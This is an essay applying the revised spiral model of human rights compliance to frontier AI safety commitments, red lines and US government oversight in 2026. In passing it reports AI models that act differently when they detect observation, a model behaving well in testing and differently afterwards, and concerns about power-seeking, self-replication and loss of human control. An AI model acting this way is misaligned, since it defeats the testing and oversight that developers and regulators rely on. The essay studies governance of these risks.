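# The revised spiral model's scope conditions and frontier AI governance

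## What does the revised spiral model say?

The spiral model is a theory in political science about how governments come to respect human rights. It describes five phases through which pressure from abroad and from a country's own citizens moves a government from violating a norm to following it. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published it in 1999 in *The Power of Human Rights*, a volume of country studies. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013) extended it to great powers, corporations and guerrilla groups in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*. Most of the revision concerns scope conditions, the circumstances that make an actor who has accepted a norm more or less likely to obey it.

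Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public promises about safety, and so have governments. The scope conditions address whether promises of this kind change behaviour, though they come from work on human rights.

### The five phases

The model grew out of earlier work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck. Citizens whose government ignores them can take their complaint abroad, to campaign groups, foreign governments and international organizations, which then put pressure on the government at home. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang effect. The spiral model describes what happens when this is repeated over many years, usually with a domestic opposition that is a little stronger each time.

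In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of the 2013 book, Risse and Ropp go through the phases in order. Chile under General Augusto Pinochet, one of the countries they counted as a success in 1999, is a convenient example.

The model's first phase is repression. In the years after the coup of September 1973, Chile's military government killed or "disappeared" more than three thousand people and tortured tens of thousands. A regime in this phase often controls information so well that its opponents cannot force it even to deny abuses, and Risse and Ropp found that the phase tends to last a long time. Chile's was relatively short because churches and exiles got the news out quickly.

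Denial begins once groups abroad have gathered enough evidence to accuse the government publicly. The government disputes both the facts and the norm, and its officials say foreigners have no right to judge how it treats its own citizens. Pinochet agreed in 1975 to admit a United Nations working group, then cancelled the visit at the last moment. Risse and Ropp still see this phase as progress, because even a government that argues back angrily has begun to discuss human rights, which makes socialization possible. Socialization is the process by which an actor comes to follow a group's norms, whether from conviction or because it knows what others expect.

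In the next phase, a government makes tactical concessions, which give up little and are meant to reduce the pressure, without accepting the norm behind them. It may free a few prisoners, tolerate some demonstrations or sign a treaty. In 1977 Pinochet dissolved the secret police but set up a successor agency, and the following year he let the UN group in. These steps can hurt a government more than it expected, because they give domestic groups room to organize. By 1983 Chileans were holding mass protests against the regime. Risse and Ropp call the phase precarious, because a government that faces a growing opposition can either concede more or return to unrelenting repression.

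In the fourth phase the norm gains prescriptive status, meaning that the government now treats it as valid. The government ratifies the relevant treaties, changes domestic law and creates human rights institutions, and its officials refer to the norm routinely. The boundary with the previous phase is blurry in practice. Chile ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988, days before Pinochet lost the plebiscite that led to the end of his rule, and one can read the ratification as acceptance or as one more concession. The evidence of acceptance is clearer for the elected government that took office in 1990, which accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and appointed a truth commission.

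In the last phase, rule-consistent behaviour, the conduct itself changes and stays changed. In Chile, for example, state agents stopped making opponents disappear, though Pinochet kept command of the army until 1998 and prosecutions came slowly.

Three processes push a government along this path. It adapts for advantage, as when it frees prisoners to win back aid. It argues, and begins to be bound by what it has said. Eventually officials follow the norm out of habit. The 1999 team looked for the sequence in eleven countries and found it across different regions and kinds of regime, with the phases growing shorter between the 1960s and the 1990s. They had picked the countries in pairs, a success and a failure from each region. Pairing cases this way helps show what drives change, but it cannot show how often a government that enters the spiral completes it.

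### Why the authors revised the model

By the time of the second book, that gap had become hard to ignore. Every state had ratified at least one human rights treaty, so ratification was no longer much help in predicting how a government would behave. *Human Rights* (Risse and Börzel 2012), a working paper that summarizes the then forthcoming book, reports that a decade of statistical research had found that ratification did not automatically lead to compliance. Some researchers even concluded that violations became more severe after a government ratified. The 1999 book had never claimed that ratification was enough, but Risse and Ropp concede that they had under-specified the step that comes after it. They had described local reformers using foreign support to defeat their domestic opponents, but had not specified when the reformers would win.

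The revision therefore focuses on the gap between commitment and compliance. Commitment means that an actor accepts a norm as valid and binding on itself. A state usually does this by signing or ratifying a treaty. A company or a rebel group must at least state that it intends to treat a code of conduct, even a voluntary one, as obligatory. Compliance means sustained behaviour and domestic practice that conform to the norm, which the 1999 model called rule-consistent behaviour. Risse and Ropp place the two at opposite ends of a continuum. They also say that commitment first appears during the phase of tactical concessions. This makes the definitions difficult to apply, because commitment requires acceptance, but observers see a signature, and a government can sign for purely tactical reasons.

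The revised model also drops the 1999 assumption that every violation is a government's choice. Under that assumption, a dictator tortured because it helped him stay in power, and the torture would stop once enough pressure had changed his mind or removed him. This fits Pinochet's Chile, where the army obeyed orders, but not a state whose government signs a treaty in good faith and then cannot make its own police respect it. Risse and Börzel suggest that such cases account for part of the gap between ratification and conduct that statisticians had found and other scholars had attributed to cynicism.

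The first book, published in 1999, also overlooked some actors. It assumed that a core of established democracies respected human rights and could teach others to do the same. It did not examine the United States, which broke the norm against torture after 2001 under George W. Bush, or China, which continued to resist foreign criticism of its human rights record. It paid little attention to companies, which by 2013 were making human rights commitments instead of waiting for domestic law to bind them.

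Critics complained more generally that the model was teleological because it treated every government as moving towards the same outcome. The scope conditions partly answer this criticism by explaining why an actor might stop halfway and stay there.

### Four mechanisms

Before they turn to the conditions, Risse and Börzel sort the ways of moving an actor towards compliance into four mechanisms.

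Coercion leaves the actor little choice. Courts and police can enforce a norm inside a country, and another state can use force from outside. The Responsibility to Protect principle is ultimately meant to justify such outside force when rulers will not or cannot protect their people from gross abuses.

In the revised model, incentives matter more than coercion. They leave the decision with the target but change the consequences of each option. Sanctions penalize violations, and rewards such as foreign aid make compliance more attractive. The line between incentives and coercion is blurry, because a severe enough sanction also leaves the target no real choice.

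Persuasion covers both argument in the strict sense and naming and shaming, the public exposure of a violator. When persuasion works, its effect tends to last longer than that of sanctions and rewards, which leave an actor's interests unchanged. Risse and Börzel add that persuasion by the better argument alone is extremely rare in international affairs, where argument is mostly mixed with incentives. Shaming works only if the target, or some audience that matters to the target, believes in the norm.

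The revised model adds one mechanism, capacity-building, which means training, education and institution-building for actors who would comply if they could. Risse and Börzel draw here on the management school of compliance research, whose members had long argued that much non-compliance is involuntary. They write that the other three mechanisms "will not do the trick" where a government lacks the means to enforce a norm.

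### The scope conditions

Which of these mechanisms works, and on whom, depends on the scope conditions.

Regime type means whether a government is democratic or authoritarian. In the 1999 country studies, authoritarian states other than Morocco improved their record only when the regime fell or democratized, and later statistical work found democracies much more likely to comply. Risse and Börzel expect regime type to affect the choice of mechanism too. Courts, persuasion and shaming should work well in a stable democracy, where respect for rights is already part of politics. Sanctions and rewards may backfire there because people can take them as an insult. Risse and Börzel suggest the opposite might be true for autocracies.

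In the revised spiral model, state capacity is a matter of consolidated or limited statehood. A consolidated state can make, implement and enforce decisions for the whole country. Statehood is limited wherever a government cannot do this, which may affect part of the territory, a policy field or a section of the population. Pakistan's government, for example, held a monopoly of force in much of the country but had little control over the tribal areas. Limited statehood also occurs in richer countries. Italy could not enforce the law in the south against people involved with the mafia. Risse and Börzel insist on speaking of *areas* of limited statehood rather than weak or failed states, so a government can be strong in general and still be unable to enforce its decisions in one field.

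Whether implementation is centralized or decentralized depends on who has to comply. The actor that makes the commitment is the rule addressee, and the actor whose behaviour has to change is the rule target. Implementation is centralized when the addressee directly controls the required behaviour. In a consolidated state, for example, the leadership commands the army through a clear hierarchy and can order soldiers to stop torturing people. In most countries, however, local authorities have a large say over the police, so a torture ban is harder to carry out in police stations. Implementation is harder still when a state makes the commitment but private firms or families have to change. The condition also applies within non-state organizations. Rebel groups with a clear hierarchy follow humanitarian rules more often than loosely organized ones, and the longer a company's supply chain is,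 the harder it is for the company to keep to labour standards.

Material vulnerability, which Risse and Börzel regard as the straightforward kind, means exposure to economic or military harm that others can inflict. Guatemala or Kenya has more to fear from sanctions than Russia or China, and a consumer boycott hurts a small firm more than a large oil company. Risse and Börzel claim only that sanctions and other material pressure are less likely to move powerful actors, not that such actors are immune. In their judgement, sanctions alone would probably not move Russia or China from commitment to compliance, even if the whole international community joined in.

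Social vulnerability means exposure to criticism that comes from wanting good standing in a group. The more an actor cares about belonging, and the more the group cares about the norm, the better shaming and persuasion should work. States that have an insecure identity or want to rise in the world's esteem are the most likely to be vulnerable in this way. So are rebels who expect to win a civil war, since they will soon want other governments to recognize them. For companies with a brand to protect, social vulnerability can become material vulnerability, as it did for Shell when consumers boycotted it over Nigeria. In the 1999 model, social pressure ran only from the critics to the violator. The revised model corrects this by including actors with enough standing to answer with a counter-discourse, a rival justification that weakens the criticism. Asian governments did this in the 1990s by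 appealing to "Asian values", and the Bush administration did it for a time after September 2001 by defending harsh interrogation.

The revised spiral model has four or five scope conditions, depending on whether one counts the two kinds of vulnerability separately. Risse and Börzel use both counts within a few pages. More importantly, regime type and state capacity apply only to states, while centralization and both kinds of vulnerability apply to any rule target, including a company.

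### Ability and willingness

Some of the conditions affect an actor's ability to comply, and others affect its willingness. Risse and Börzel make a first attempt to apply this distinction to states by classifying them by regime type and state capacity. A consolidated autocracy violates human rights because it is unwilling to respect them. A democracy with areas of limited statehood, such as India, does so mainly because it cannot control parts of its territory or its police. An autocracy with limited statehood has both problems, and a consolidated democracy mostly complies.

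The concluding chapter of the 2013 book presents a fuller version as two grids, one for the ability to comply and one for the willingness. Each grid crosses two conditions and rates every combination as having a high, mid-level or low probability of compliance. The extreme combinations are listed below, and the mixed cases lie between them.

| Grid | Conditions crossed | Most favourable combination | Least favourable combination |
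|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to comply | State capacity and centralization | Consolidated state, centralized implementation | Limited statehood, decentralized implementation |
| Willingness to comply | Regime type and vulnerability | Democracy that is vulnerable to pressure | Autocracy with little vulnerability |

The chapter illustrates the range with two human rights norms at nearly opposite extremes. One is the ban on female genital cutting, in an authoritarian state with weak institutions. The government may sign the relevant treaty and even pass a law, but the rule's targets are families and local practitioners in thousands of villages, many of whom regard the practice as a duty. Officials rarely reach those villages and cannot enforce the law there, so the state has little ability to comply even if it is willing. Its willingness is also doubtful, because an authoritarian government has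 no settled habit of respecting rights that critics could appeal to, although one that depends on foreign aid may still respond to donors.

The other norm is the abolition of the death penalty in a democracy. The state itself carries out executions, so once a legislature or a court has ruled them out, only a small number of officials have to stop, and no private person's habits need to change. Outsiders can also easily check whether the executions have stopped. Risse and Börzel cite the political scientist Beth Simmons, who argues that governments have complied better with this norm because public authorities carry out the punishment centrally and others can monitor them.

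Japan still executes people, although it is a consolidated democracy that controls its own prisons. This doesn't contradict the model, because Japan has never accepted abolition as binding. The scope conditions concern what happens between commitment and compliance, so the grids yield no prediction for an actor that has made no commitment.

The grids are harder to use than they look, for two reasons. The willingness grid puts material and social vulnerability on a single axis, although a country can have one without the other. For example, it may be too rich for sanctions to have much effect but still care a great deal about what others think of it. Also, regime type and state capacity apply only to states, so when the rule target is a company, the ability grid is left with only the centralization axis and the willingness grid with only the vulnerability axis.

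The book also gives no rule for combining the two grids. Many cases will score well on one and badly on the other, such as an autocracy with firm control over its agents that could end torture but is unwilling to. One natural reading is that the lower score decides, since an actor has to be both able and willing to comply. The book's remark that pressure and persuasion fail where capacity is missing gives some support to this reading.

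Risse and Börzel's own data do not fit that reading neatly. They plotted 129 developing and transition countries by degree of statehood and degree of democracy, and looked at which ones protected civil rights. Most of the violators were authoritarian or semi-authoritarian states with limited statehood, as the theory predicts. Part of that match comes from the measures, because the democracy scale already counts freedom of expression and of assembly, which are civil rights. But Georgia, Haiti, Niger, Mali, Papua New Guinea and Lebanon all had areas of limited statehood and did not systematically violate civil rights. Risse and Börzel conclude from cases like these that consolidated statehood is not a necessary condition for compliance. If so, a low score for state capacity makes an actor's compliance less likely but does not rule it out, and anyone who applies the grids has to judge case by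 case how much a strength on one can make up for a weakness on the other.

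## Can a model built for human rights be applied to AI safety?

The scope conditions are used to estimate how likely an actor is to keep a promise, so they apply only once a promise has been made. In human rights there is usually a treaty, and people who disagree about whether a government tortures can at least agree that it promised not to. AI safety has no single equivalent text. The term covers several norms, some much more precise than others, and a company or government can satisfy one while ignoring the rest.

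Neither book on the spiral model discusses AI, so anything the scope conditions imply about frontier developers is an inference from research on other subjects. Early research on AI governance offered little theory to compare with the model. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that existing work was mainly descriptive or policy-oriented, and they urged political scientists to bring in theories about power, interests, ideas and non-state actors. The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes many overlapping principles, laws and technical standards over which no single body has final authority. Gasser also describes something close to socialization among officials, who borrow approaches from one another at conferences, in standards bodies and on informal calls. This is evidence that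 norms spread between rule-makers, but it doesn't show whether developers behave differently as a result.

### Three candidates for the norm

The loosest candidate for an AI safety norm is the general declaration that AI should be safe. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and in 2023 the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Commitment to such a norm means a vote or a signature, whatever the government's motive. Compliance is much harder to describe because most of these texts contain few prohibitions. A government that funds a large safety institute and one that does almost nothing can both claim to comply.

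In the spiral model, the declarations fit the tactical concessions stage. Officials now routinely talk about AI safety, but prescriptive status also requires changes in law and institutions, which a declaration does not oblige anyone to make.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more definite. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models came to them. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if the company judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. If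 no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The promise to halt is strong on paper, but the company chooses the threshold, tests the AI model and judges whether the mitigations are good enough, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. They still count as commitment under the revised spiral model, because voluntary codes qualify.

Some compliance is easy to check. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, and anyone can see whether one exists. It is harder to check whether a company has kept its promise to halt unsafe models. If it has never halted one, its models may all have been safe enough, or it may have set its thresholds too high or broken its word, and these can look the same from outside.

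The Seoul commitments fall somewhere between the model's stages of tactical concessions and prescriptive status. Companies have written internal rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is roughly comparable to a government changing its domestic law. Critics can now cite those rules when challenging the companies, but the existence of the rules doesn't show how well the companies have followed them.

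The most precise candidate is the red line, a flat prohibition on a particular use or behaviour of AI, but it is still largely a proposal. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the signatures of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, separates bans on uses, which restrict people, from bans on behaviours, which restrict a system's design. A ban on uses might forbid the police to conduct mass surveillance with AI, even if the system is capable of it. Under a ban on behaviours, a system would be designed to refuse to help build a biological weapon, no matter who asked or how they phrased the request.

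For red lines, commitment would mean that governments signed such an agreement. Compliance with a ban on uses would mean that police forces, firms and other users refrained from those uses. Compliance with a ban on behaviours would require developers to show with high confidence, before release, that their systems would not cross the line. The essay compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove that failure is extremely unlikely before a plant runs. It concedes that the developers of many current language models probably cannot provide such proof. If so, strict enforcement would keep those models off the market, which gives governments a good reason to hesitate before signing.

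A campaigners' call cannot yet be rated on the grids, because the actors it would bind have not committed to it. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, but they did not set those thresholds. A few bans on particular uses of AI have gone further. For example, the EU's AI Act prohibits public social scoring, which gives the norm against it prescriptive status inside the EU.

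None of the three candidates followed Chile's path. The companies that signed at Seoul had not first spent years denying documented abuses. This may matter more than it seems, since Pinochet's concessions were useful to Chileans partly because churches, exiles and lawyers had fought for them and were ready to use them. When a promise is made before there is much of a campaign, fewer people are ready to enforce it.

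### Harm that has not happened yet

In the denial phase, critics rely on evidence of harm. Critics of Pinochet could name people who had disappeared, but the harms that most worry supporters of the Seoul commitments, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened, so nobody can testify to them. A developer accused of recklessness can therefore answer that nothing has gone wrong.

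One reply is that AI already has victims. The Future Society, which co-founded the red lines campaign, held a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. They discussed chatbots that encourage self-harm and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The session summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, also reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, and the European Commission have opened formal investigations over sexualized deepfakes of children. The spiral model requires people with a complaint, a company to accuse and an authority willing to listen, and cases like these supply all three. But they support rules about children and chatbots, and a parent's testimony isn't evidence of whether a company has set its biological weapons threshold too high.

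For the larger risks, the closest equivalent to testimony is a test result. Participants in the London session cited models that act differently when they detect that humans are observing them. Such results are evidence, but a company can dispute whether the behaviour would occur outside the laboratory. Several participants worried that the industry's demand for quantifiable proof could delay action indefinitely.

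A company can break a promise to take precautions even if no one has been harmed yet. If it promised to test a model before release and skipped the test, it broke the promise on the day of release, and an employee can testify to that. This argument applies to the Seoul commitments because they prescribe procedures, but it applies much less to a general declaration.

### Norms that nobody has pinned down

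The norm against torture has a settled core, even if people argue about its edges, but much of AI safety has no such core. The OECD essay gives the example of a red line against "power-seeking" by an AI system. It is unclear whether that would cover a persuasive answer, or a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. The London participants had similar trouble setting a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. They noted that this has already begun and proceeds continuously, so any limit will look arbitrary. They identified seven areas for red lines, from manipulation to lethal autonomous weapons, but did not fully agree on the specific prohibitions.

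But human rights norms were also contested, and argument helped to clarify them. After 2001, the Bush administration's lawyers argued that waterboarding was not torture, and the treaty's definition alone did not settle the dispute. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that regulators and experts clarify AI norms deliberately, by marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour and then working through cases to shrink the grey area between them. A ban on self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, should be easier to define than a ban on power-seeking because it refers to identifiable actions. For biological and chemical weapons, existing conventions already provide a core of clear prohibitions. Several participants in the London session wanted to extend those conventions to AI instead of negotiating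 new and possibly weaker treaties.

The 2013 book also warns that the benchmark for measuring the gap between promises and conduct changes over time. Human rights institutions have asked more of governments, and governments have accepted more obligations, so the gap can widen even when conduct stays the same or improves. A wide gap therefore does not prove that the institutions had no effect. Similarly, a company that adopts a demanding safety framework and meets most of it may show a larger gap than a rival that promised very little.

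For AI, though, the benchmark can also be lowered. A government cannot rewrite the convention against torture on its own, but a company can revise its safety framework, and it may do so just as a model approaches a threshold. Some revisions will be honest corrections of a badly chosen limit. Observers can guard against the others by keeping the old text and judging the company against both versions. The Future Society reports support for a technical form of this, in which developers would make tamper-proof commitments about a system's capabilities and constraints before deployment.

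### Breaches inside a company

Most people will never see a frontier developer's test results. Participants in the London session expected companies to claim trade secrecy, and both companies and governments to invoke national security. They also pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a human who approves a system's decisions has reviewed them.

Secrecy alone does not prevent the model from applying to AI. Torture is also carried out in secret, and survivors, relatives and doctors reveal it. The companies and guerrilla groups that Risse and colleagues added to the model in 2013 are often at least as hard to inspect as a government, yet the research that Risse and Börzel cite on rebel hierarchies and supply chains still found patterns. So researchers can study the model's scope conditions in organisations that are not states and that resist outside inspection.

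Violators in the human rights cases know that they are in violation, as an army does when it tortures prisoners. An AI developer, however, may sincerely believe that its model stays within a threshold and be wrong, because nobody can yet reliably trace why these systems produce the outputs they do. If a model behaved well in testing and differently afterwards, its developer would be misled along with everyone else. Shaming is of limited use against such an error. In the revised model's terms, the company is unable to comply, and the remedy is capacity-building. But capacity-building in human rights usually means passing on skills that someone already has, such as how to run a police force without beatings, whereas some of the science that AI developers need does not exist.

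Independent testing would still narrow the problem. The London participants strongly agreed that governments should require outside evaluation before deployment. This would catch companies that conceal a breach and some that are unaware of one.

### Restraint that depends on a rival

A government that stops torturing its prisoners loses nothing if a neighboring government continues, but a developer that halts a dangerous model may lose customers and staff to a competitor that continues, and the model may appear anyway. States face the same difficulty. Tallberg and colleagues note that countries with lighter regulation might gain a competitive edge, which could set off a race to the bottom. Participants in London thought any universal red line on rapid capability growth would first require coordination between the United States and China, which they considered hard to secure at present, whatever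 the two governments' talks may achieve.

Torture differs less from AI safety than it seems to, because governments that torture often claim that stopping would deprive them of intelligence about their enemies. The Bush administration said so openly. The wider cases in the 2013 book are even closer to AI safety. A clothing company that pays for safer factories has higher costs than competitors that do not, and a rebel group that spares civilians may be fighting an army that kills them. Some companies and rebel groups complied anyway, so a competitive disadvantage does not rule out compliance.

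How much a developer loses by complying also depends on the norm. It loses little by refusing to generate child abuse material or to help a stranger culture a pathogen, because few legitimate customers want either. The competitive problem comes mostly from promises to delay or abandon a more capable model, including the promise to halt that makes the Seoul commitments worth having.

This difference weakens the analogy more than the other three. The spiral model describes how pressure affects one actor at a time. It doesn't account for an actor that would gladly comply if its rival did but will not move first. Arms control has had to deal with that situation for decades, through reciprocal limits and verification, and is probably the better guide for the promise to halt.

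### What would count as a failed prediction?

Critics can call a theory unfalsifiable when conditions are added to it after some of its cases have gone wrong. A defender of the spiral model can count a government that signs a treaty and obeys it as a success, and explain one that signs and carries on as before by saying that a scope condition was missing. Social vulnerability is the condition most open to this charge because it is easy to infer from the outcome, by assuming that a government cared about its reputation only if it gave way under criticism. There is also no rule for combining the two grids, which leaves even more room to explain a result afterwards.

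The charge that no evidence could contradict the theory is partly fair, but it is weaker for conditions that researchers can measure separately from the outcome, such as state capacity. Risse and Börzel gave up the idea that compliance requires consolidated statehood because their own country data contradicted it.

A fair test on frontier AI would need the same discipline. Before looking at conduct, researchers would have to rate how directly each company controls its models and how much it depends on public trust, and record the wording of its promises. They would also have to decide in advance that loosening a threshold so that a finished model can pass counts as a breach.

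The model would fail if, over several years of releases, companies with tight control and a valuable reputation broke their promises as often as companies with neither. A single breach would prove little, since the conditions only make compliance more or less likely. A particularly awkward case for the model would be a company rated highly on both conditions that announced that an AI model had passed its threshold, admitted that it had no adequate mitigation, and released the AI model anyway. Defenders might reply that a rival had left the company no choice, but that argument would be fair only if they had listed the rival's conduct among the conditions before the release. The test also needs a time limit. Chile took about seventeen years to get from the coup to an elected government, and without a deadline anyone can explain away a broken promise by saying that the process is unfinished.

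## Can governments make AI developers comply?

When a government promises that frontier AI will be safe, companies must do most of the work to keep that promise. Whether the government can make them comply depends on state capacity. The United States and Britain are consolidated states by any ordinary measure, but even their statehood may be limited in frontier AI.

### Statehood limited by sector

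Börzel and Risse (2013) argue in *Human rights in areas of limited statehood* that fully consolidated statehood is the exception in the world today. They distinguish territorial, sectoral and social limits on statehood. In Somalia, a territorial case, the capital suffered years of civil war while the province of Somaliland stayed fairly calm. Their social examples include the drug trade in New York, London and Berlin, whose governments otherwise function well. They say less about sectoral limits, which matter most for AI.

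The revised spiral model uses regime type and statehood to distinguish unwilling governments from incapable ones. Where a government is incapable, according to the model, campaigners can put pressure directly on whoever is committing the violations, such as a company or a rebel group.

In AI policy, unwillingness is easy to mistake for incapacity, because a government with no legal power to stop a release looks helpless even if its legislature has chosen not to pass a law. If the legislature could pass one and agencies could apply it, the government lacks the will to regulate. It lacks capacity if the law exists and officials still cannot tell whether a company is obeying it.

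### What governments can see and understand

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Congress gave its American counterpart in the Commerce Department much less to start with, up to $10 million in 2024. In late 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both institutes depend on agreements with developers, and neither has statutory power to demand a model from a company that declines or to block a release because of what its testers find.

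President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful AI systems to test them and share the results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements restored officials' access but not the developers' obligation. Since the government had been able to impose that obligation before, a lack of will explains its absence better than inability does.

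Access is of little use to officials who cannot interpret what they see. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land reports, argues that a model that looks unremarkable in isolation can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. Testers therefore have to examine whole systems, which few people can do. If officials define a dangerous model too broadly, they will exhaust that small pool of experts, but too narrow a definition will leave dangerous models unexamined.

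The US government has also made its own shortage worse by substantially cutting its cybersecurity workforce in the year and a half before June 2026. Nguyen's colleague Matthew Ferren suggests that the Treasury Department now has a leading role in testing frontier models because it is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity capacity is still intact. The government chose to make these cuts, but a later government that wanted strict oversight would inherit the shortage and could not fix it quickly.

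Developers in China need official clearance to offer chatbots to the public, and the government can veto AI products and control what they can output. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this power as a warning to Washington. The threat of a veto gives companies a strong reason to show officials the product before release. But checking whether a chatbot produces forbidden political statements is much easier than finding out whether it can help someone break into a power grid, and there is little public evidence of how well Chinese regulators can do the harder test. Risse and Börzel did not count China among the consolidated states in 2012, though they were rating the whole country and not its technology regulators.

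### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The White House responded by drafting an order under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days before release. In late May it abruptly postponed the signing, to which it had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). PPC Land attributes the delay to objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for the examination.

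Shortening the window may have been reasonable, since three months is a long time in such a fast-moving industry. But testers were already scarce, and they lost two thirds of their time because companies objected to a voluntary review.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify. Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The 30-day period ends when those partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. The order explicitly does not authorize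 mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

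The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House accord that developers joined in September is also voluntary. The framework's secrecy is a particular problem for the spiral model, because campaigners cannot accuse a company of breaking rules they have never seen.

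### Stopping a release

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could stop a developer without the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

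*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of software. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

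This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier AI is beyond the state's control. The Italian government could not use a letter to shut down a group that was beyond its control, such as the mafia.

The episode is weaker evidence that the government understood the technology. Sacks said the warning came from a trusted partner of both sides that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. Sacks said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were not unique to Fable. The government published no test of its own that could settle the dispute. It had acted on one company's findings about another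 company's product, and it needed Anthropic's engineers to fix whatever was wrong.

OpenAI soon faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that OpenAI cooperated with Anthropic's treatment in mind. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and Conner is inferring the motive, since OpenAI described the talks as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. The inference is still reasonable, because Anthropic had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier.

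Judging by the law alone, the state had seemed weaker than it proved to be. A writer for Just Security argued that courts would immediately obstruct any mandatory permit system without a statutory basis. That may well be right, but courts rule only on cases that someone brings, and a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The export controls made a developer stop doing something. An earlier dispute tested whether the US government could make the same developer provide something it had refused to.

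Most of the known facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

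On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a risk to it.

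Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying it, sent Amodei revised contract language and told him "we are very close here".

Hegseth had used two statutes, so the case went to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one designation and the wider bans. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down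 during an operation. Anthropic remained excluded from military contracts and said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

The department punished Anthropic severely, but the company had not dropped its two restrictions. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether compulsion would have worked. He had an easier option, because OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within about a day of the break. When one developer refuses a state's request, the state can often get what it wants from a competitor.

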